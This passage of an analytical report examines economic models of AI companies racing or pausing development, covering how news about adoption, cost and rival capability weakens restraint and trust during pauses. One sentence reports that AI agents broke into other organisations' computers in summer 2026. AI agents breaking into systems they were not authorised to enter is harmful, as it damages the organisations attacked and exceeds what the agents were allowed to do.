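The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both companies get by racing, and the left-hand side is the danger they accept for it. In the example, the cutoff is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the hazard is 0.6, so pacing is slightly better. A company's value is $P = 0.4$ if both pace and $R \approx 0.385$ if both race. With a ten-year unit, these equal 4.00 and 3.85 years of its current profit.

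This comparison assumes both companies do the same thing, but it also shows what one company can achieve alone. A company that races forever sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both were racing. Its profit is never lower than under joint racing, because its rival can't go faster than top speed. It can therefore guarantee itself at least $R$, whatever the rival does. If $R$ is larger than $P$, permanent pacing is impossible, because either company would do better by leaving.

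Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of rules where neither company could gain by changing only its own. In most of the paper, each company's rule depends only on the two companies' current capabilities and the safety level, and it must be the best choice from every possible position. Below the cutoff, "always race" is an equilibrium, and there is no equilibrium in which companies that start tied at the safety level pace forever.

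Rules that also depend on past behaviour can't sustain permanent pacing below the cutoff, but they could allow partial restraint. Fudenberg and Koh prove that constant racing is the only possible outcome below the cutoff if $r+\lambda$ also exceeds $(\alpha^2+\beta^2)/(\alpha-\beta)$. In the example, that threshold is 5 and $r+\lambda$ is only 3.6. So when pacing "fails" in the calculations below, permanent pacing fails, but the companies might still hold back some of the time.

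### A prisoner's dilemma with a reply

Above the cutoff both companies prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would like even more to race while the other paces. Suppose they had to choose once, at the start, and could never change speed afterwards. The model's formulas then give these values, in years of current profit:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | 4.00 | 2.78 |
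| **Company races** | 4.76 | 3.85 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both companies race and end up with 3.85 when they could have had 4.00. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that contrasts AI with nuclear arms races, objects to describing AI competition this way. In this example, the description would be correct if companies chose their speed only once, but not if they can watch each other and respond.

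When companies can respond to each other, one that stops pacing can't expect its rival to keep pacing. One rule that sustains restraint is to pace until somebody speeds up and then race forever. Under that rule, a company that speeds up gets 3.85 years of profit, instead of the 4.76 it would get if its rival kept pacing. Continuing to pace gives it 4.00, so it prefers to pace. Fudenberg and Koh also construct a more forgiving rule, in which a company that has fallen behind races only until it catches up.

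But restraint isn't the only equilibrium at this level of hazard. If each company expects the other to race whatever happens, racing is the best response. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader at the safety level whose capability is 0.1 ahead of its rival's. (The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under a rising one.) If the leader slows down, lets the rival catch up and then has to race anyway, it gets 3.40 years of current profit on the ten-year scale, compared with 3.45 if it races from the beginning. By the same formulas, it would get 3.70 if it slowed down and the rival stopped racing after catching up. The leader's best choice therefore depends on whether it expects the rival to keep racing once they are level.

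"Always race" stops being an equilibrium when the hazard $\lambda$ exceeds a second cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$. A company with a lead controls the frontier alone. If it slows from top speed to $g$ for a while, it gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ and avoids a hazard of $\lambda$. The rival races either way, so its behaviour doesn't affect the comparison. In the example this cutoff is 1.0, and above it a leader gains from pacing briefly even against a rival that never slows down. A company level with a racing rival would still lose by slowing, since the rival would take them both above the safety level anyway. But "always race" has to be the best rule in every position to be an equilibrium, and above the cutoff it isn't the best rule for a leader.

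If the hazard is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on expectations. Above 1.0, the pacing rule is still an equilibrium, but universal racing no longer is.

### Matching news to the model

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss ChatGPT, DeepSeek or surprises of any kind, so the table's matching of news to quantities is original to this report. Other matchings are possible. Each row changes the starting example only as described. Values are in years of the profit companies earned before the news.

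| What companies learn | Change | First cutoff | Second cutoff | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 3.85 | Yes |
| The market is twice as big | All profits double | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.00 | 7.69 | Yes |
| Better models earn more | $\alpha = 2.4$ | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.35 | 4.55 | No |
| Better models take more from rivals | $\alpha = 2.4$, $\beta = 1.4$ | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.00 | 3.85 | Yes |
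| Development can go faster | Top speed 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.00 | 4.35 | No |
| Better models earn more, and the danger is greater | $\alpha = 2.4$, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.35 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Development can go faster, and the danger is greater | Top speed 1.3, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.00 | 3.85 | Yes |

The starting example is close to the cutoff. Permanent pacing fails if either $\alpha$ or top speed rises by more than 10 percent. How often real news would make it fail depends on how close companies are to the cutoff, which nobody has measured.

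### More customers, or a bigger reward for the best model

The effect of an adoption surprise on restraint depends on what rivals conclude from it. Among the invented releases, the popular model had ten times the expected users but was no more capable than expected. If rivals conclude only that the market is bigger, every company's profit rises by the same factor at every level of capability. The larger market increases both the gains from winning and the losses from a disaster, so racing and pacing rise in value together and the choice between them doesn't change.

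*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), a companion model, shows that this result does not depend on the exponential formula for profit. In that model, a company that stops developing can't start again. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier past the point where the percentage gain in profit from further progress falls to the level of the hazard. Doubling a company's profits doesn't change that percentage.

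The news is more dangerous if it shows that customers will pay much more for a better model. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 2.4 lifts the first cutoff to 0.7, above the hazard of 0.6, so permanent pacing fails. This can happen before profits rise or the companies gain any customers. They may have learned only that the next improvement will bring in more money than they had thought.

Customers might instead move to whichever company has the better model, without spending more in total. That raises $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together. If both rise by 0.4, the growth that companies get from advancing together doesn't change, so the first cutoff stays at 0.5. The second rises from 1.0 to 1.2, which widens the range of hazards at which mutual racing can also persist. Two companies already pacing could continue, but it would be harder to get two racing companies to switch to pacing.

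ChatGPT could have been any of these. Tens of millions of new users suggested a large market, which on its own would change nothing. The threat to Google's search engine was closer to a rise in both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and talk of a first-mover advantage pointed to a bigger reward for being ahead. Google couldn't tell from user counts alone which of these it was facing. It would have needed to know whether people were choosing ChatGPT because it was better than other chatbots, but in December 2022 most people had no other chatbot to try.

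The conclusion that a larger market doesn't affect the choice rests on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that the companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Suppose that their managers also dread a disaster for other reasons, as much as they would dread losing 2 years of the original profit, and that this dread doesn't grow with the market. In the row where $\alpha$ is 2.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the dread would reduce the expected value of racing, after discounting, by about 0.33 years of the original profit. Racing beats pacing by only 0.20 years in that row, so the companies would keep pacing. If the market doubled, the advantage of racing would rise to 0.40 years while the reduction stayed at 0.33, so the companies would race. A boom in demand can therefore weaken restraint, because it increases the financial advantage of racing without strengthening the managers' other reasons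 to avoid a disaster.

The other assumption is that top speed doesn't depend on how much the companies earn. If new customers pay for data centres that allow faster development, an adoption surprise eventually raises top speed.

### Faster development for the same money

Development costs nothing in the model, so a cost surprise can't enter it as a saving. It can enter as speed if companies spend the savings on better models, as Amodei expected. If the same budget allows 30 percent faster progress, top speed rises to 1.3 and the first cutoff becomes

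$$(1.3-0.5)(2-1) = 0.8.$$

Top speed never limited pacing, so the value of pacing stays at 4.00 years. The value of racing rises from 3.85 to 4.35 years, above the value of pacing, and permanent pacing fails.

Cheaper methods might also help safety researchers. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are few companies, more resources can sometimes lead them to do more safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, that would raise $g$. But a 30 percent rise, matching the rise in top speed, would not be enough. It would take $g$ to 0.65 and the cutoff to 0.65, still above the hazard of 0.6. Safety work would have to go 40 percent faster, raising $g$ to 0.7, to bring the cutoff back down to 0.6.

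However, much of the surprise about DeepSeek-R1 was over its price, which is weak evidence of how fast anyone can develop a better model. If cheap competition halved every company's profit at every level of capability, the choice between racing and pacing would not change. Cheap models might also stop the leaders from charging extra for a small advantage. That would lower $\alpha$ and make pacing easier to sustain. With $\alpha$ at 1.8, the first cutoff falls to 0.4. News of one cheap model could therefore raise top speed and reduce the reward for developing at that speed, and there is no way to tell in advance which effect would be larger.

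### News that a rival is ahead

Capability news is the hardest to match to a single quantity. The advanced model among the invented releases was ten months ahead of trend. Its developer's rivals would learn that they were behind, and perhaps also that the frontier was further above the safety level than they had believed. They might also revise their estimates of the danger, top speed, or what developers earn from better models.

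A gap changes behaviour even when both companies follow the pacing rule. The follower races until it catches up. Its speed doesn't move the frontier, so it adds no danger as long as it stays behind, and catching up increases its profit. The leader then has to decide whether to wait. Suppose it is at the safety level with a lead of $G$. If it paces, the rival gains on it at speed $1-g$, or 0.5, and catches up after a time $2G$. The leader's own progress and the rival's happen to cancel out in the example, so its profit stays flat during the wait. After that they pace together. The leader's value per unit of current profit is therefore

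$$\int_0^{2G} e^{-3t}\,dt + 0.4\,e^{-6G} = \frac{1}{3} + \left(0.4-\frac{1}{3}\right)e^{-6G}.$$

Racing forever would give it 0.385. Waiting is better only if the lead $G$ is below about 0.044. A lead of that size is roughly five months of development at top speed on the ten-year scale, and gives the leader about 14 percent more profit than the follower. With a larger lead, both companies prefer to keep racing, even though the hazard is high enough for two level companies to pace.

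The largest lead at which the leader still waits depends on the hazard and on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader waits if its lead is no more than about 0.29, or almost three years of top-speed development. At a hazard of 1.0 or higher, it waits regardless of its lead. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each rise by 0.4 and the hazard stays at 0.6, the limit falls from about five months to under four. News that customers switch easily therefore does not change the first cutoff, but it makes restraint more fragile because a smaller lead is enough to end it.

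A follower that hurries after a capability surprise hasn't necessarily abandoned restraint. OpenAI's effort to catch up after Gemini 3 would look the same under the pacing rule as in an unlimited race. But under the pacing rule, the leader then waits and the follower slows down when it draws level. Neither Google nor OpenAI is known to have behaved that way.

Companies may also learn that the frontier is already above the safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a system remains dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, so two evenly matched companies that pause give up growth and still bear the risk while they wait. In the example, they will pause only if the frontier is less than about 0.019 above the safety level, a gap that takes about four and a half months to close. If the gap is larger, both prefer to race forever. At a hazard of 0.9, they will wait up to about 15 months.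 A company that learns how capable its systems are only after they pass the safety level may therefore have less reason to stop than one that learns earlier.

News of greater danger has the opposite effect. Raising the hazard to 0.9 makes pacing an equilibrium again in both of the table's failed cases, because 0.9 is above the first cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.8. But mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because 0.9 is below the second cutoffs of 1.2 and 1.6. Companies that had already begun racing would therefore still have to persuade each other to stop.

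The same release can bring both kinds of news. OpenAI's mathematical proof made restraint harder if it convinced companies that better models would earn more, but easier if it convinced them that the systems were more dangerous. Rivals may also lower their estimate of the hazard if a company releases a chatbot to millions of people and nothing terrible happens. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 would be enough to end pacing, even if profits and speed stayed the same.

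Faster safety work helps in every case, because companies then give up less growth by pacing. When $\alpha$ is 2.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, raising $g$ from 0.5 to just over 0.57 brings the first cutoff back down to the hazard. News of a breakthrough in safety research could therefore undo the effect of news that better models earn more.

### Learning inside and outside the model

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model are never surprised, because they know the hazard, the safety level and how profits depend on capability, and these relationships don't change. Each row of the table describes two companies that have always faced the same conditions. The table does not show how companies would behave during a shift from one row's conditions to another's, or how they would act if they expected more news. For example, a company that thinks restraint will soon collapse may want to build a lead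 before it does.

The assumption about the hazard is the most doubtful of these, because real companies disagree about the danger. Pacing requires both companies to prefer it, so frightening news has to convince both of them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2.4, so that the first cutoff is 0.7. If one company puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.6, the second will leave the pacing path, because by its own estimate it can guarantee itself more by racing.

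In the main version of the model, each company also sees the other's capability immediately. In reality, laboratories keep new systems internal for a time, and Fudenberg and Koh find that such a delay makes pacing harder to sustain. The model also has only two companies, but a cost surprise may bring in more. According to UChicago Harris, each company in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model shifts resources from safety to speed as the number of companies grows.

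### A prize for the winner

Gan's model, published in November 2026, allows for more than two laboratories and treats the reward for speed differently. Each laboratory has an enterprise value $B$ if no catastrophe happens, and one of them also wins a commercial prize $\Pi$. If a laboratory reaches the end of the takeoff period (when AI surpasses human scientists in every field) before a rival, each month of its head start multiplies its odds of winning against that rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

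Gan then asks how much safer a month of delay has to make the world before a laboratory will accept it. Let $N$ be the number of laboratories, $r$ the monthly discount rate, and $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ the prize's share of the industry's total value. By arriving a month earlier, a laboratory gains $r$ from getting its money sooner and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ from better odds of winning. But it counts only one $N$th of the hazard that its speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month reduces the total hazard by at least

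$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, this comes to 8.3 percent a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points, the hazard that each laboratory leaves to others for 0.5, and discounting for 0.25. Under a common rule that set the same pace for all three, the delay would be acceptable at 0.25 percent, since one of them would win the prize at any pace.

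Gan separates the two causes of racing by removing them one at a time:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

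Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds closes only 39 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including its chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, but that falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent.

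These percentages don't show how much real racing comes from competition for a prize. Gan assumed that laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and chose $\kappa$ to reproduce that share. Discounting and shared danger could explain very little of that share, so competition had to account for the rest.

In both models, a uniformly larger market doesn't change the pace, because doubling both $\Pi$ and $B$ leaves the prize's share $\pi$ the same. Changing the share has a large effect. When Gan lowers it from 50 to 25 percent and keeps $\kappa$ fixed, capability research falls to about 8 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. At a share of 75 percent, the laboratories put everything into capability research except the 5 percent reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

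In Gan's model, a laboratory's payoff doesn't include revenue from customers during the takeoff period. The popular AI model would therefore change the pace only by changing beliefs about the final prize, for example by leading laboratories to expect that the company with the most users now will keep them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every improvement brings an immediate payoff, without anyone having to win a prize.

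A cost surprise could increase the number of laboratories. With the prize fixed at three times $B$, the reduction in hazard that a laboratory demands in return for a month's delay rises from 5.0 percent with two laboratories to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. These figures assume that an additional laboratory adds no danger of its own at a given pace. If it does, each laboratory may spend a smaller share on capability research, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

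Complete openness would have the opposite effect. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and research by any of them would raise the danger for all. They would stop racing and slow to the pace set by the common rule. DeepSeek took a small step in this direction when it published R1's weights and training method. But when only one company discloses its findings, its rivals can keep theirs private and use what it published to go faster.

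## Which kind of news most weakens restraint

In the models, a surprise matters only because it changes companies' estimates of profit, speed or danger, and any kind could push a company past a pacing cutoff. Which kind does the most harm in practice depends on what managers infer from it and whom they have to convince. There is a serious case for each of the three kinds.

### Adoption: a bigger reward and no warning

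News of a rival's record user numbers suggests that holding back costs more money than anyone had thought. It isn't evidence that the system is dangerous, so a manager weighing profit against danger raises only the estimate of profit. Adoption news also reaches the people who approve budgets, including directors who can't interpret a benchmark score but can see that a competitor has gained tens of millions of users. Google had a powerful chatbot before ChatGPT, but it reportedly planned to accept more risk only after ChatGPT became popular.

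Adoption news weakens restraint through profit only if companies conclude that a better model would raise their profits by a larger percentage than they had expected. A market that grows by the same factor for everyone doesn't change the choice between racing and pacing, and some good news about demand even favors stopping. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives an example in which two companies sell the same product and better technology only makes it cheaper to supply. The cost per unit starts at 1, and $a$ is the highest price any customer would pay. When $a$ is 5, competition carries the technology no further than 0.59 in the model's units. By the same formula, the limit falls to 0.25 when $a$ is 7, and both companies stop immediately when $a$ is 9. A company with a wide profit margin gains little, in percentage terms, from cutting its costs further, so it will accept less danger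 to do so.

The main objection is that a company can answer a popular product with products of its own. OpenAI moved computers from training to serving users after ChatGPT's launch, and in December 2025 it put its chatbot ahead of other projects. Neither decision made the next frontier model arrive sooner.

Supporters of the adoption argument can reply that the diversion is temporary. Microsoft announced its new investment in OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT came out, and companies eventually spend money like that on chips for training. They are right, but even on this view the delay lasts a year or more, and safety research can also advance in that time. Widespread use can also expose problems that no one saw before release, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. The adoption argument is therefore strongest for decisions about when to release a finished system and weaker for decisions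 about how fast to build the next one.

### Capability: the rival is ahead and the method works

A country's beliefs about a rival's capability can evidently be enough to make it hurry, even when there are no customers to win, as in the race for the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that some Manhattan Project physicists feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller privately urged the US government to allow more time for calculations and tests. The government put development ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

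It is less obvious that a company will speed up when it learns it is behind, because it might give up instead. According to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), companies in earlier models of two-stage research races try hardest when they are close together. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets companies build up knowledge as they work and finds that, under some conditions, the one behind tries to catch up. News of a small gap should therefore provoke more effort than news of a hopeless one.

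Capability news also shows that something is possible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied companies that don't know how hard their research problem is. (The "hazard rate" in the title is the rate at which research succeeds.) When a rival solves an early stage, a company's chance of winning falls, but it also learns that the problem may be easier than it feared, a reaction Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?"

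Suppose a company thinks a new training method has a 30 percent chance of working. Trying it would cost \$1 billion, and success would bring in \$3 billion. The expected income is $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ billion dollars, which is less than the cost, so the company doesn't try it. Then a rival makes the method work. The company now puts the chance at 100 percent, but it expects only \$1.5 billion because it would be second. That is still more than the cost, so the company starts work.

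The rival's success made the project worthwhile even though it halved the reward. It could have removed up to 70 percent of the reward without lowering the expected income. If the company had given the method a 90 percent chance of working from the beginning, it would have expected \$2.7 billion, and the same success would have cut this to \$1.5 billion. A rival's success encourages others most when they doubted that the method would work. Gemini 3 may have had this effect, because many people in the industry had thought that further pre-training would bring little improvement.

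Doubt grows when nobody reports a success. Song and Zhao consider two companies working on a problem that may be impossible. If it can be solved, each company solves it at a rate $H$. If both publish a solution as soon as they have one, a company that began with confidence $\alpha$ has, after a time $t$ without news,

$$\frac{\alpha e^{-2Ht}}{\alpha e^{-2Ht}+1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.5$ a year, confidence falls to 14 percent after a year with no announced success. A success announced at that point would raise it sevenfold.

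However, rivals don't always hear of a success. In Choi's model, companies can't hide one, but in Song and Zhao's they can. They publish an early solution but keep a later one secret, hoping that the other company will soon give up.

Capability news can also support restraint, because a more capable system may be more dangerous. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer. A rival's advance that includes such behavior raises the estimated hazard as well as the estimated reward.

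But the two lessons are not equally easy to learn. A working system is close to proof that a method works. The evidence of danger is often ambiguous, and much of it comes from internal tests that rivals never see. A company can also believe the evidence and still continue. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which the danger a technology has created remains after development stops. A company then gives up further progress only if the growth in profit from it is no greater than

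$$\frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the discount rate, $\lambda$ is the hazard that already exists and $\lambda'$ is the rate at which progress increases it. Suppose $r$ and $\lambda'$ are both 0.1 and progress raises profit at a rate of 0.3. With an existing hazard of 0.1 the expression equals 0.5, and the company stops. With an existing hazard of 0.4 it equals 0.2, and the company continues, because it now has less of a future to protect. Frightening news therefore helps most when stopping would remove the danger.

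### Knowing how close a rival is

Even without news, companies hold some belief about their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked whether more accurate knowledge would make a race safer. In their model, each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity ($e$) measures how bad a rival's success would be, from 0 (no worse than one's own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

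If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, $e$, capped at 1. At maximum enmity ($e = 1$), a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the leader then learns that its lead is only 0.2, the chance rises to 80 percent. A capability surprise about a rival laboratory, such as the one DeepSeek caused, would have this effect.

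The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of capabilities, high enmity ($\mu = 2$, $e = 1$) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Narrow range, moderate enmity ($\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but AI companies can't return to it because they can measure their own systems. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and which of them is safer depends on the circumstances.

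Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead model two states developing a military technology, where the state that is ahead can still lose. If a state's performance is ahead by $d$, its chance of winning is $1/(1+e^{-md})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when $m$ is 1 and 88 percent when $m$ is 10. When information is public, rivals compete less if they find that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are highly decisive.

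These results compare fixed states of knowledge and don't track how behavior changes after a surprise. They still suggest that capability news is most harmful when it shows that a rival is close behind and companies believe a small lead will decide the race.

### Cost: more competitors and weaker limits

A cost surprise can bring in new competitors, so any agreement to hold back needs more members, and each of them might break it. If a company is 90 percent confident that any given rival would keep to a pause, and the rivals decide independently, it can be 59 percent confident that five rivals would all comply, but only 35 percent confident that ten would.

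More efficient training methods also undermine limits on computing power. An agreement might ban training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations because a dangerous capability takes that many. If someone then finds a way to reach the same capability with $10^{25}$, companies could build the system without breaking the agreement. Officials could lower the limit, but they would first have to learn of the method, and the new limit would cover many more companies.

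A newcomer that is far behind may not matter to the leader, though. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader looks only at the team in second place. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends only on the most advanced company. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state with low capability refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A small company that reproduces last year's best model at a tenth of the cost may take some customers, but it gives the leader little reason to cut its tests.

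One reply is that teams in a larger field are usually closer together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the average gap between the best two of $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, moving from two teams to five halves that gap from a third to a sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. But the calculation assumes that newcomers are as likely to be highly capable as the existing teams, which the objection denies. The overall effect of more competitors on effort is also unclear. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), more competitors tend to make each company work harder for a given level of optimism, but the number of companies also affects how quickly they become pessimistic.

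A company can cause harm without threatening the leader's position. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous the more its eventual loser affects safety relative to the winner. If a cheap system well behind the frontier could still help someone build a weapon, a pause among the leaders would not remove that danger, and they might reasonably question whether pausing was worth the lost profits.

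If the newcomer is close to the frontier, the objection fails, but then the alarming news is largely about capability. Kimi K3, which came third on a broad index, worried investors even though its price was not far below its rivals'. News about cost alone is therefore probably the slowest of the three to weaken restraint. Its effect may also be the hardest to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a cheap method once it is public.

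### Trust during a pause

The three arguments so far concern how reward and danger affect restraint. A pause also depends on whether each company believes the others will keep to it, and the kinds of news differ more sharply in how they affect that belief.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is not this type. Two trustworthy companies can either both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out.

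At low trust, neither way of stopping works, and both companies race until disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping on an agreed date is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, because neither company will stop first. At high trust, a company gains by stopping first if its rival is otherwise likely to continue, which limits the chance that two trustworthy companies race forever. That chance is at most a quarter when the odds of trustworthiness are twice the level at which high trust begins.

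At some levels of trust, faster detection does harm before it helps. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example, with a year as the unit of time and trust of about 8 percent. Values are in years of current profit. The example assumes an extreme hazard, a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year of continued development, which is why so little trust can be enough.

| Average time to detect a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
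|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a four-year detection delay, a company does best to stop on the agreed date, because waiting for confirmation means years of exposure to disaster. When the delay falls to a year, waiting is better. Each company then wants the other to stop while it checks, and the agreement collapses. Going first is still worth less than racing, and becomes the better option only when the delay is about three months. In this example, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the average delay is between roughly 7 and 28 months, so an inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would make matters worse.

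Fudenberg and Koh consider only news that a rival has stopped. News about its products should affect trust as well. Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that its rival is observing a pause, and the rival then reveals an unexpected capability. A cheat might do so 60 percent of the time. An honest company might do so 10 percent of the time, for example by releasing a system that it had finished before the pause. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rival is honest falls to

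$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

If the rival's existing product had unexpectedly become popular instead, the company would have learned almost nothing about whether the rival was cheating. An honest rival's product can become popular as easily as a cheating rival's, so the company's confidence would have stayed at 90 percent.

The fall to 60 percent could end a pause. With a discount rate of 30 percent a year, a hazard of 0.55 a year, an average detection delay of one year and the other values unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a boundary of 66 percent. Both companies race forever below that boundary and going first can be worthwhile above it, with no intermediate zone.

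The suspicion may be mistaken. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that had finished training months earlier, and an honest company might likewise have several unreleased systems when a pause begins. If honest companies reveal unexpected capabilities 30 percent of the time, confidence falls only to 82 percent and the pause survives. Companies could protect a pause from false alarms by telling one another, or an inspector, what they have already built.

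### What players did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, provides direct evidence on how people respond to a rival. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs, with each participant playing a company developing a technology. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Players could see the rival's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

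The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, and tied players shared it. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices the player had made, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The data didn't support the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing a maximum of 60 percent, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

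Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if the rival had just done so. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the rival, the coefficient was 0.607 ($p = 0.002$), which means the odds of an unsafe choice were $e^{0.607} \approx 1.83$ times as high after an unsafe move by the rival. If such a player would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing the unsafe option, the chance after that move was about 65 percent.

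The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a player one step further behind had about 34 percent higher odds of choosing the unsafe option (coefficient per step of lead −0.296, $p = 0.048$). The effect was not statistically significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices ($p = 0.113$). Players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival seem, if anything, to have been more likely to choose the unsafe option again when they were ahead (the relevant coefficients sum to +0.17).

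These analyses were exploratory, so chance may explain some of the results, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as causal. The setbacks harmed only the player who suffered them, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

The experiment gives the capability argument some support, since players seem to have responded to a rival's conduct and perhaps to its progress. It can't rank the kinds of news, because the prize was 100 units in every game and nobody received a surprise about demand, cost or what the technology could do. Researchers could double the prize halfway through some games and move the rival several steps forward in others, then compare how often players switched to the unsafe option.

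### A company's own delay and a mutual pause

The ranking may depend on the kind of restraint. A company that postpones a release for two months of extra testing doesn't need anyone's agreement, and its main loss is customers. Suppose a rival's product gains 1 million users a month, a fifth of whom would otherwise have chosen the company's product. The company loses 400,000 customers over the two months. If the rival turns out to be gaining 10 million users a month, the company loses 4 million at the same share. Adoption news therefore increases the expected loss from waiting, and the company can't recover these customers by trusting its rival more. A capability surprise increases that loss much less if few people can use the new system, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

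A mutual pause on more capable models still lets companies compete for customers with the models they have, so a rival's popularity threatens the pause less, although a company that is losing customers may want to leave. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust one another, all gain a lot from cooperation, lose little if others don't reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and all lose heavily if nobody cooperates. Adoption news mainly increases the gain from cheating. An unexpected capability from a supposedly pausing rival damages trust and also shows an honest company how much it may already have lost.

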